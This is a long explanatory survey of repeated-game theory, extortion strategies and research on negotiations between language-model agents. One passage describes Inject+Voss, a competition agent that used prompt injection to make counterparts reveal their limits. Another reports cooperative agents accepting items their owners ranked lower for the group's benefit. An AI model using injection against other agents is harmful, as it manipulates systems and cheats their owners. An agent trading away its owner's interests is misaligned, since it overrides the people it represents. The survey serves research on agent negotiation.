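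The folk theorem generalizes this result. Roughly, if the players care enough about the future, any feasible average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than it could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself 1 point per round by defecting.

Repetition makes fair dealing possible for selfish players, but it does not rule out exploitation, because many unequal outcomes also meet this condition. For example, one player could always cooperate while the other defects every third round. The first would average 2 points and the second 3.67. The first player is still better off than with endless defection, so it may accept the arrangement.

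### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's previous move. It won again in a second tournament with 63 strategies, where entrants did not know how long the matches would last.

*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* points out that tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a match. It won because it earned a high average across all its matches, mostly by sustaining cooperation that benefited both sides. Axelrod concluded that a successful strategy should never be the first to defect, should retaliate but also forgive, and should not try to outdo its opponent.

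Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the time. Otto Borufsen's more elaborate variant of tit for tat won 31%. It can break out of cycles of retaliation, and it stops cooperating with opponents that seem random or hostile. When Knight and colleagues added newer strategies, they found that the original set of strategies had been especially favorable to tit for tat.

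In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 45,600 tournaments with random selections from 195 strategies. No strategy did well in all of them, and earlier winners such as tit for tat were no longer among the best. Successful strategies still tended to be nice and to reciprocate, but they were also "a little bit envious" and adapted to how cooperative the other players were. In the negotiation tournaments, the best strategy also depended on who else took part.

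### Extortion

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player can tie the other side's long-run payoff to its own without knowing the other side's strategy. They called the strategies that do this zero-determinant strategies. Some are extortionate, meaning that the player's gain over mutual defection is a fixed multiple of the other side's.

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) programmed a strategy that depends only on the previous round. If both sides cooperated, it cooperates again with probability 0.69. If it defected while the partner cooperated, it cooperates with probability 0.54. It always defects after the partner defects.

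The extortioner cooperates 64% of the time with a partner that always cooperates. The partner then averages 1.91 points per round and the extortioner 3.73. Compared with the 1 point each would get from mutual defection, the partner gains 0.91 and the extortioner gains 2.73, three times as much. This ratio holds in the long run whatever the partner does, so a partner that cooperates less also lowers its own payoff. A partner that cares only about its own points should therefore always cooperate.

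Hilbe and colleagues had 60 students play 60 rounds each against a strongly or mildly extortionate program, or against a generous one that was not designed to earn more than the student. The students did not know they were playing against a computer. They cooperated 34% of the time with the extortionate programs and 68% with the generous ones. The extortionate programs outscored the students in every comparison, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

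When students resisted the strong extortioner by cooperating 10 percentage points less, they each lost about 1.1 cents per round and the program lost 2.9 cents. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generosity.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found conditions in which extortion worked. They used the same strongly extortionate and strongly generous programs with 256 students, but varied the number of rounds and whether the students knew they were playing a computer.

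| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Students did not know it was a computer | Generosity earned more | Generosity earned more |
| Students knew it was a computer | No significant difference | Extortion earned 30% more |

In the long game against a known computer, students eventually cooperated about as much with the extortioner as with the generous program. The extortioner averaged 2.94 points per round over the whole game. In the last 60 rounds it averaged 3.13, more than the 3 points from constant cooperation. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine and need time to discover that giving in raises their own score. So an owner cannot assume that people who know they are bargaining with software will punish it as they would a person.

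Neither experiment let participants switch partners, so both tested only one kind of resistance. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort one another but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation collapse. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes how a bonus for the higher scorer in a pair protects extortioners. A competition that rewards agents for beating their counterparts could have the same effect.

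### Partners that hold firm

An extortioner has to adapt if its partner never changes strategy. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) identifies "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner earns the most by offering an equal split. The argument that a partner should give in assumes that the extortioner will never change.

The strongly generous program in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment, for example, fixes the relation between the two payoffs so that the other side falls below 3 points by only a third as much as the program does. Combining this relation with the extortioner's fixed ratio gives the long-run payoffs when the two play each other.

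| Extortioner's gain as a multiple of its partner's | Extortioner's points | Generous program's points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (an equal split) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The more unequal the split the extortioner demands, the less it earns. It still outscores its partner, so it will change course only if its goal is to earn more points rather than to stay ahead. The generous program also loses a lot until the extortioner changes, so holding firm is risky against one that never adapts.

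Extortioners also do badly against one another, because two of them end up defecting forever. According to *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), this prevents extortion from lasting in a single large population whose members copy successful strategies, although extortion can help cooperation get started there. Extortion does better when two populations play against each other, in the one that changes more slowly.

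### Partners that can leave

An extortioner keeps its fixed ratio by balancing rounds that favor one side against later rounds that favor the other. *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control* (Kangas, 2026) proves that if the partner can quit after any round, no strategy in the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs can guarantee a fixed relation between just the two sides' total payoffs. The partner can quit before the balancing rounds arrive. Any relation a player can still guarantee must also include how long the game lasts.

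However, the proof concerns exact relations, and quitting does not necessarily help the partner catch up. Against Hilbe and colleagues' strong extortioner, a partner that cooperates once and leaves gets 0 points while the extortioner gets 5. If the partner cooperates once, defects once and then leaves, its expected gain over mutual defection is still a third of the extortioner's. No rule for when to quit gives it a larger fraction on average. Leaving hurts this extortioner mainly by cutting off its future points.

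In the simple model, the extortioner earns 3.73 points per round with a fully cooperative partner, compared with 3 from mutual cooperation. The partner earns only 1.91, so it has an obvious reason to leave if it could get 3 elsewhere. The extortioner earns less in total by extorting if a fair relationship would last more than 1.24 times as long as the extortionate one.

But the freedom to leave also helps cheats. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, simulated populations whose members could leave after any round and find a new partner who knew nothing about their past. If everyone cooperated in the first round of every relationship, a cheat could defect, leave, and do the same to the next partner, so such a population cannot be in equilibrium. In stable strategies, players defect for one or more rounds, then cooperate with partners who stay.

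Even so, the option to leave raised average cooperation by 42% across the conditions that Graser and colleagues simulated, though they note that the exact figure depends on the range of conditions they chose. Cooperative players tended to stay together, while defectors kept returning to the pool of players looking for partners.

The hotel figures can show how easily an agent could gain by cheating one partner and moving on to the next. Suppose an exploited partner leaves after one deal and a fairly treated one stays for five. If finding a new partner takes as long as making a deal, the exploiting team averages 0.97 / 2, or 0.49, per period, and the fairer team averages 3.4 / 6, or 0.57. If the search takes half as long, the exploiting team averages more, at 0.65 against 0.62. An agent with a steady supply of uninformed partners has little reason to treat any of them fairly, unless its reputation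 spreads.

### Accepting an unfair deal without rewarding it

An agent that refuses every deal it considers unfair may lose a lot when the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, a forum post about an idea from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a compromise in which an agent accepts less than its fair share only if the other side also does worse than it would have under the fair deal.

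The post uses a four-round prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 12 points if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. The two agents can read each other's code, so each can predict what the other will accept. If an agent is known to accept 9 points while the other side gets 14, others will offer it only that deal. It should therefore refuse, even though 9 is more than the 8 points from mutual defection.

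Now suppose the other side sincerely believes that 11 points for the agent and 13 for itself would be fair. Accepting would reward that belief and give others a reason to adopt it. But the agent can safely accept 10 points if the other side gets 11. Both do better than with mutual defection, and the other side gets less than the 12 it would get from an equal split.

| Outcome | Agent | Other side | Sum | Product of gains over 8 |
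|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 12 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Other side's idea of fairness | 11 | 13 | 24 | 15 |
| Compromise | 10 | 11 | 21 | 6 |
| No agreement | 8 | 8 | 16 | 0 |

The compromise has a much lower joint score than the deal the agent refuses. Judged by this negotiation alone, the refusal looks purely wasteful, but it is meant to discourage unfair demands in future ones. An agent can therefore lower the joint score by resisting exploitation as well as by exploiting the other side.

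One reader of the post suggested wasting less by giving each side the amount the other considers fair for it. In the example, the agent would get 11 and the other side 12, which is better for both than the compromise. Another reader objected that each side could then lower the other's payoff without lowering its own. A small penalty for disagreement would restore the incentive to be reasonable.

The proposal assumes the agent already knows what is fair, as the post acknowledges. The proposal also depends on the other side's alternatives. In the post's example, a buyer gets a lower price but can buy only half as many paperclips. That buyer loses nothing if the shop next door will sell the other half on the same terms.

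### Trading concessions across deals

Agents can also avoid exploitation by agreeing to compensate later for a poor deal. *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf* (Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) argues that negotiating agents need a long-term perspective, and notes that most research has looked at single encounters. The effort of learning what an owner wants is more worthwhile if the agent negotiates often.

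Repeated dealing also makes new trades possible. Suppose one household needs electricity tonight and its neighbor will need some tomorrow. Each night, getting the electricity raises the utility of the household that needs it by 0.9, and giving it up lowers the other's utility by 0.2. If they negotiate each night separately and without money, the household with electricity to spare has no reason to give any away. If they treat the two nights as one deal, each gains 0.7. Baarslag and colleagues suggest applying this idea to energy sharing, smart homes, and self-driving cars that give way to each other at intersections.

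Trading favors over time is difficult because agents may not know what they will need later. They could keep a ledger of favors or use a virtual currency, but someone would have to decide how much each agent starts with and what happens when an agent runs out. A reputation system could let a different partner return the favor. Owners' preferences can also change over weeks or months, so an agent might trade away something its owner will later want.

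Ramchurn and colleagues built and tested agents that promise rewards in a second negotiation to get a better deal in the first. In their example, a car seller offers at least 10% off next year's servicing if the buyer takes a blue car instead of a red one. An agent can also ask for a reward, conceding now in exchange for better terms later. Each promise narrows the range of terms the agents can discuss in the second negotiation. The protocol records the promises, and the researchers assume in their experiments that agents keep them.

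Two agents negotiated over four issues, and each agent cared more about two of them. The researchers compared ordinary concession strategies with two ways of using rewards. The first added rewards to the offers those strategies produced. The second, the reward-based tactic, offered rewards and also conceded most on the issues that seemed to matter most to the other side.

| Agents | Offers per agreement | Success rate | Utility per agreement | Expected utility |
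|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary strategies | 547 | 87% | 1.84 | 1.60 |
| Ordinary strategies with rewards | 58 | 99% | 1.90 | 1.88 |
| Reward-based tactic | 26 | 100% | 2.02 | 2.02 |

The utilities here are summed over both agents, and expected utility also counts failed negotiations. The reward-based tactic raised expected utility by 26% and needed 21 times fewer offers. But utility per agreement rose by only 10%, so more than half of the gain came from reaching agreement more often. When agents using the reward-based tactic negotiated with agents that simply added rewards to ordinary offers, each side got a utility of about 0.96 per agreement, so neither exploited the other.

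Rewards did not prevent exploitation in general. In another test, Ramchurn and colleagues raised the total utility that one agent aimed for over the two negotiations and kept its opponent's target at 0.5. Once the first agent's target passed 0.7, its utility rose and its opponent's fell sharply, but the two agents still reached agreement as often as before. Rewards also became less useful when the second negotiation was further away, because the agents valued it less.

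The results show that agents can gain by trading concessions over time when something guarantees their promises. But the second negotiation took place whenever the first ended in a deal, however unequal the terms, so the results don't measure how much an agent would lose if an exploited partner could refuse to negotiate again.

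## What do negotiations between language-model agents show?

Agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, take instructions and negotiate in ordinary sentences. Experiments with these agents show how an aggressive agent can lose a deal when the other side walks out, but they provide much less evidence on whether an exploited agent would refuse to deal again.

### The MIT competition

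*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that MIT researchers ran in early 2025. PNAS published the study in 2026. Each entrant wrote a prompt that told a language model how to negotiate. In the first round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final round, 197 agents bargained over an employment contract, a rental contract and the price of a chair. In each scenario, every agent negotiated with every other agent in both roles, for a total of 180,098 negotiations across the two rounds.

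All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The organisers told the model to behave as if it had never learned anything about negotiation and to follow the entrant's advice instead. Differences in results therefore came mainly from the prompts.

The competition used four scores:

- Value claimed: what an agent won for its own side. For the table and chair, this was the gain over the next best offer elsewhere. For the contracts, it was a number of points, up to 3,500.
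- Value created: the sum of both sides' points, which is total utility. The organisers used it only for the contracts.
- Subjective value: the counterpart's answers to the questionnaire that Curhan, one of the organisers, had helped develop for people.
- Efficiency: how few messages the two sides needed to reach a deal.

Impasses were common. The agents reached a deal in 75% of the table negotiations, 68% of those over the chair, 69% of those over the employment contract and 63% of those over the rental contract. An impasse earned each side 0 in the price negotiations and 500 points in the contract negotiations.

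### How impasses change the ranking

Vaccaro and colleagues had another language model rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning how much it emphasised friendliness and empathy. The model also rated dominance, meaning how much the prompt emphasised firmness and arguing for one's own interests. A prompt can score high on both. The table shows the average change in an agent's own result when its prompt was 50 points warmer.

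| Negotiation | All sessions | Only sessions with a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Table | +$6 | −$6 |
| Chair | +$3 | −$1 (not significant) |
| Employment contract | +112 points | −33 points |
| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points |

Warm agents accepted slightly worse terms but closed more deals. The published averages imply that a rental deal was worth about 2,720 points to each side, or 2,220 more than an impasse. An agent that settles for 90 points less per deal therefore scores higher on average if it raises its share of sessions with a deal from 63% to 66%. Leaving out the failed sessions would make cold agents look more successful.

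The advantage of warmth also depends on what the parties get without a deal. If an impasse had been worth 2,000 points instead of 500, avoiding one would have gained an agent much less. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes Curhan's caution that a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other side treats it coldly. The parties that are easiest to exploit therefore get the least protection from the threat of a walkout.

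Dominance had less consistent effects. In the chair negotiation, an agent whose prompt was 50 points more dominant earned about $4 more per deal, and $3 more when impasses were counted. In the other three negotiations, dominance had no significant effect on an agent's own result over all sessions.

These effects are small. Warmth and dominance together explain about 1% or less of the variation in points between individual sessions. The researchers also did not assign warmth at random, so the people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. The 157 people who entered both rounds made their agents colder and more dominant, on average, for the second round, so they seem to have drawn the opposite lesson from the first.

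### What the other scores measured

The competition's scores partly measured the same thing. When two agents agreed on an employment contract, their combined points were nearly always close to 4,290, with a standard deviation of only 87, so the score for value created mostly measured how often an agent reached a deal.

The same is true of subjective value. After agreeing on a contract, agents rated the experience about 5.6 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3. The overall averages imply ratings of about 2.3 after an impasse. Agents' own points varied by around 400 from deal to deal, so those with poor terms must have been nearly as satisfied as those with good ones.

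That makes these ratings a poor test of whether exploitation damages a relationship. Vaccaro and colleagues checked AI ratings against people's by having a language model read 228 records of negotiations involving people and answer the questionnaire from each person's point of view. The model's ratings correlated at 0.58 with the person's own. But part of that agreement may come from people and models both giving impasses low ratings. In Reb's experiments, people did care how much they had won.

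The researchers did not report the product of the two sides' points, but it would probably have shown a similar pattern. If the two sides share 4,290 points and each typically ends up about 420 away from an even split, the average product is only 4% lower than if they always split evenly. An impasse lowers the product by about 95%. An agent's average joint utility would therefore have depended largely on how often it reached a deal.

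### Two successful agents

One of the best agents at claiming value, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection, which tricks a language model into following instructions hidden in the text it reads. The agent got its counterparts to reveal the offers they were prepared to make. When a counterpart then proposed something worse, Inject+Voss challenged the offer. It ranked in the bottom 12% on counterpart satisfaction, and because the final ranking included that score, this kept it from winning the overall prize.

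Vaccaro and colleagues take this as a sign that exploitation harms relationships between software agents too. But satisfaction hardly varied among completed deals, so the low satisfaction score may come more from failed negotiations than from resentment over the terms. The counterparts also had no way to act on their dissatisfaction later.

NegoMate was the overall winner, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Before making any offers, it worked through its role and goals, how much each issue mattered, the worst terms it should accept and what the other side probably wanted. It then compared strategies, and kept all this reasoning hidden from its counterpart. NegoMate won more points in the contract negotiations than any other agent, and ranked in roughly the top 1% on value created and second on counterpart satisfaction.

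NegoMate shows that an agent can do very well for its owner and still score high on measures that include the other side. The combined points varied so little from deal to deal that any extra share the agent took came from its counterpart. But its counterparts were usually still much better off than they would have been without a deal.

Another entry, The Art of the Deal, had a prompt that called for ruthless tactics and dismissed fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled even to claim value. Therapist 2.0 had instructions to build rapport above all else, then use what it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It reached deals, did well for itself and left counterparts satisfied. A satisfaction score does not distinguish this tactical friendliness from real concern for the other side.

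Aggressive bargaining can succeed. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and statistical agents designed for the task in multiplayer bargaining games. It reports that the statistical agents gained the most by making aggressive proposals, although the other players often rejected them. A proposer loses little from a rejection if there is time to propose something else, whereas a walkout in the MIT competition ended the session.

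Agents in the MIT competition met the same opponents in different roles and scenarios but could not draw on earlier negotiations. The results are evidence that aggressive agents can lose the current deal, as angry negotiators did in experiments with people, but they do not show that those agents would lose future deals.

### Agents that remember whom to trust

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested agents that carry a memory from one negotiation to the next. Five parties, such as a company, a ministry and local communities, negotiate over a project with five issues. A deal needs four of the five votes. One party secretly wants the talks to fail and looks for plausible reasons to object. The same five agents hold 20 negotiations in a row, each about a new project, and the researchers ran each series ten times.

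After each game, every agent rates its trust in each of the others on a scale from 0 to 1. Only these ratings carry over to the next game. Some agents received only their ratings, while others also received instructions on how to use them when making proposals and voting. The table shows the share of games that ended in a deal when one of the four honest agents bargained hard and the other three were more flexible. It gives ranges because the researchers tried three ways of calculating the ratings.

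| What the agents received | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| No trust ratings | 36.5% | 45.5% |
| Ratings without advice | 43.0–48.5% | 35.5–45.0% |
| Ratings with advice | 42.5–52.5% | 58.0–68.5% |
| Random ratings with advice | 33.5% | 55.5% |

The largest increase was 23 percentage points, for Grok with advice. The honest agents' combined gains over no deal also rose by 43% to 45% with the two best methods. Without advice, none of the increases was statistically significant. In a second version with two hard bargainers, Grok's largest increase was 12 points, and Gemini showed no significant change.

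In the second version, 82.5% to 100% of the honest agents' ratings singled out the saboteur by the fifth game, so the agents did not lack information. To test whether they were failing to use it, Sarker and colleagues took the ratings that Grok had formed without advice and gave them to Grok agents with advice. Agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points in the version with one hard bargainer.

The agents' written reasoning suggests why they had done worse without advice. Some turned down a good deal from a party they trusted because they hoped for a better one later. Others saw that the saboteur would vote no and assumed the deal would fail, although it could have passed without that vote.

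Distrust did affect how agents voted. When an offer was worth more to them than no deal, they accepted it 46% to 58% of the time from a proposer they trusted, but only 19% to 42% from one they distrusted. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing language-model agents refusing to deal with a party because of its past behaviour, but the distrusted party's offers may also have been worse, even among those that would have left the voter better off.

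The experiment still differs from the case described in the argument for joint utility. The distrusted party wanted the talks to fail, so a rejection did it no harm, whereas an exploiter wants a deal and loses something when others refuse. The agents also could not leave the group or replace a member, so all five returned for every game regardless of what had happened in the last one.

### Agents that almost always agree

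Walkouts can discipline an aggressive agent only if its counterparts are willing to walk out, and many language models rarely do. In the trust experiment, a version of GPT-5.4 Mini that did not reason before answering reached a deal in 99.5% of games, often because agents accepted terms worth less to them than no deal.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found a similar pattern in 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between a buyer and a seller, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The two sides had to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time, compared with 63% to 75% in the MIT competition. An agent that can count on a deal risks less by making tough demands. The tasks and instructions differed between the two studies, so newer models are not necessarily more agreeable in general.

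More capable models created more value. The strongest group achieved 98.9% of the greatest possible total gain, compared with 91.0% for the weakest. The weakest group also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. All the groups took too long to agree. The agents averaged 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for ideal bargainers in the researchers' model. If each round of waiting reduces the value of a deal, the agents lost between 21% and 34% of the possible gain through delay.

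How the two sides split the gain depended more on which company had made the model. The table shows the split when models negotiated with copies of themselves and when Alibaba's strongest Qwen model sold to the strongest models from the other companies. In the last two columns, the total gain from each deal is taken to be 1.

| Agents | Buyer's share | Seller's share | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
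| OpenAI models | 40% | 60% | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Google models | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Qwen models | 70% | 30% | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Qwen selling to other companies' models | 73% | 27% | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The sum is the same in every row, so a firm could not tell from it that its Qwen agent was selling too cheaply. The product falls by only a fifth between an even split and the most uneven one in the table. A firm would learn more about how well its agent represents it from the agent's own share.

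An agent's instructions also matter. The prompts told each side how patient to be, and those instructions accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's design could explain. In Project Swap, Anthropic found that agents' results depended more on their model than on their instructions. The two experiments varied different instructions, so neither shows whether models or instructions matter more in general.

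### What agents do when they know the other side's limits

Inject+Voss gained by learning what its counterparts would accept. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) studied negotiations in which both sides have that kind of information from the start, in *Who Should Know What?*. They tested ten models, each negotiating with copies of itself, and told every agent to maximise its own gain.

In one experiment, two agents traded goods they valued differently. The researchers sometimes told each agent only which goods the other preferred, and sometimes exactly how much the other valued them. In one example with Claude Sonnet 5, agents that knew only the preferences traded two units of one good for two of the other, which produced the largest possible total gain. When they knew the exact values, one agent got two units in exchange for one. That agent gained more than before, but the total gain fell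 to 75% of the maximum.

Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer extractive if it increases the proposer's gain but reduces both the other side's gain and the total. Several models made more extractive counteroffers when they had exact values. Across all 90 trading scenarios, though, the effect of exact values on the total gain depended on the model.

In another experiment, a buyer and a seller bargain over one price. Any deal creates the same total gain, so the sum of their gains shows only whether they agreed. The researchers instead used the Nash product, calculated as the normalised joint utility from the hotel-price example multiplied by four, so that an even split scores 1 and an impasse 0. With partial information, the agents knew only whether a price existed that would benefit both. With full information, they knew what the good was worth to the buyer and what it cost the seller.

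A third experiment was an auction in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price that they could not change. With partial information, they knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. The table shows some results from all three experiments.

| Experiment and score | Model | Partial information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading goods, total gain | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
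| Trading goods, total gain | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Bargaining over a price, Nash product | GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Bargaining over a price, Nash product | Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Auction, total gain | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction, total gain | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Grok's score fell steeply to 0.17, which would mean one side took about 96% of the gain if every negotiation had ended with the same split. Grok's agents proposed more balanced prices with full information than without it, but those were not the prices they agreed on. An evaluation based on their best offers would have missed the drop.

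In the auction, full information led the agents to demand better prices, so buyers often offered less than sellers asked. Profitable trades fell through, which lowered the total gains. A researcher who reports only total gains would see this loss but miss the uneven split in Grok's bargaining.

Negotiators can use private information without revealing it to the other side by giving it to an intermediary. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), pairs of participants first reached an agreement by themselves. A language model then interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a new deal. Both sides accepted it in the large majority of pairs. Participants who had this help were more satisfied with the agreement and considered it fairer than those who did not. This suggests that negotiators often miss possible gains because neither side dares to reveal what it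 wants.

Researchers at Yale also analyzed 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models to find out which model comes out ahead and why (Newsroom America, *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks*, 2026). Yale's announcement did not name the models or the winner.

### What does an agent owe the other side?

Developers have begun to consider what rules their agents should follow. The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was consulting law firms about this. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, summarises the problem as one of being loyal to the client without disregarding the other side's interests. The newspaper relied on unnamed people who knew the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment, so these are questions under discussion rather than published rules.

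*未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that Anthropic is studying norms for negotiations between models, including how often an agent should check with its owner and how suspicious it should be of its counterpart. The company wants agents to be sceptical without becoming paranoid. Both too much trust and too much suspicion hurt agents in the experiments. Agents that trusted too easily gave away their limits to Inject+Voss, while overly cautious agents in the trust experiment rejected deals that would have helped them. Anthropic has also considered having owners sign a document setting out the agent's task and the rules it must follow.

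Lawyers are only a partial model for an agent's duty to the other side, because the American Bar Association's code allows some exaggeration about price and value. An agent that followed this code could understate what its owner would pay and so take a larger share. A low joint utility could reveal the uneven result, but not whether the agent had broken a rule.

An agent's loyalty to its client can also conflict with kindness to everyone else. According to 凤凰网, agents in Project Swap that were told to be tough did slightly better for their owners. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books their owners had ranked lower so that every participant could get one. That may have been good for the group, but those agents gave up something that belonged to their owners.
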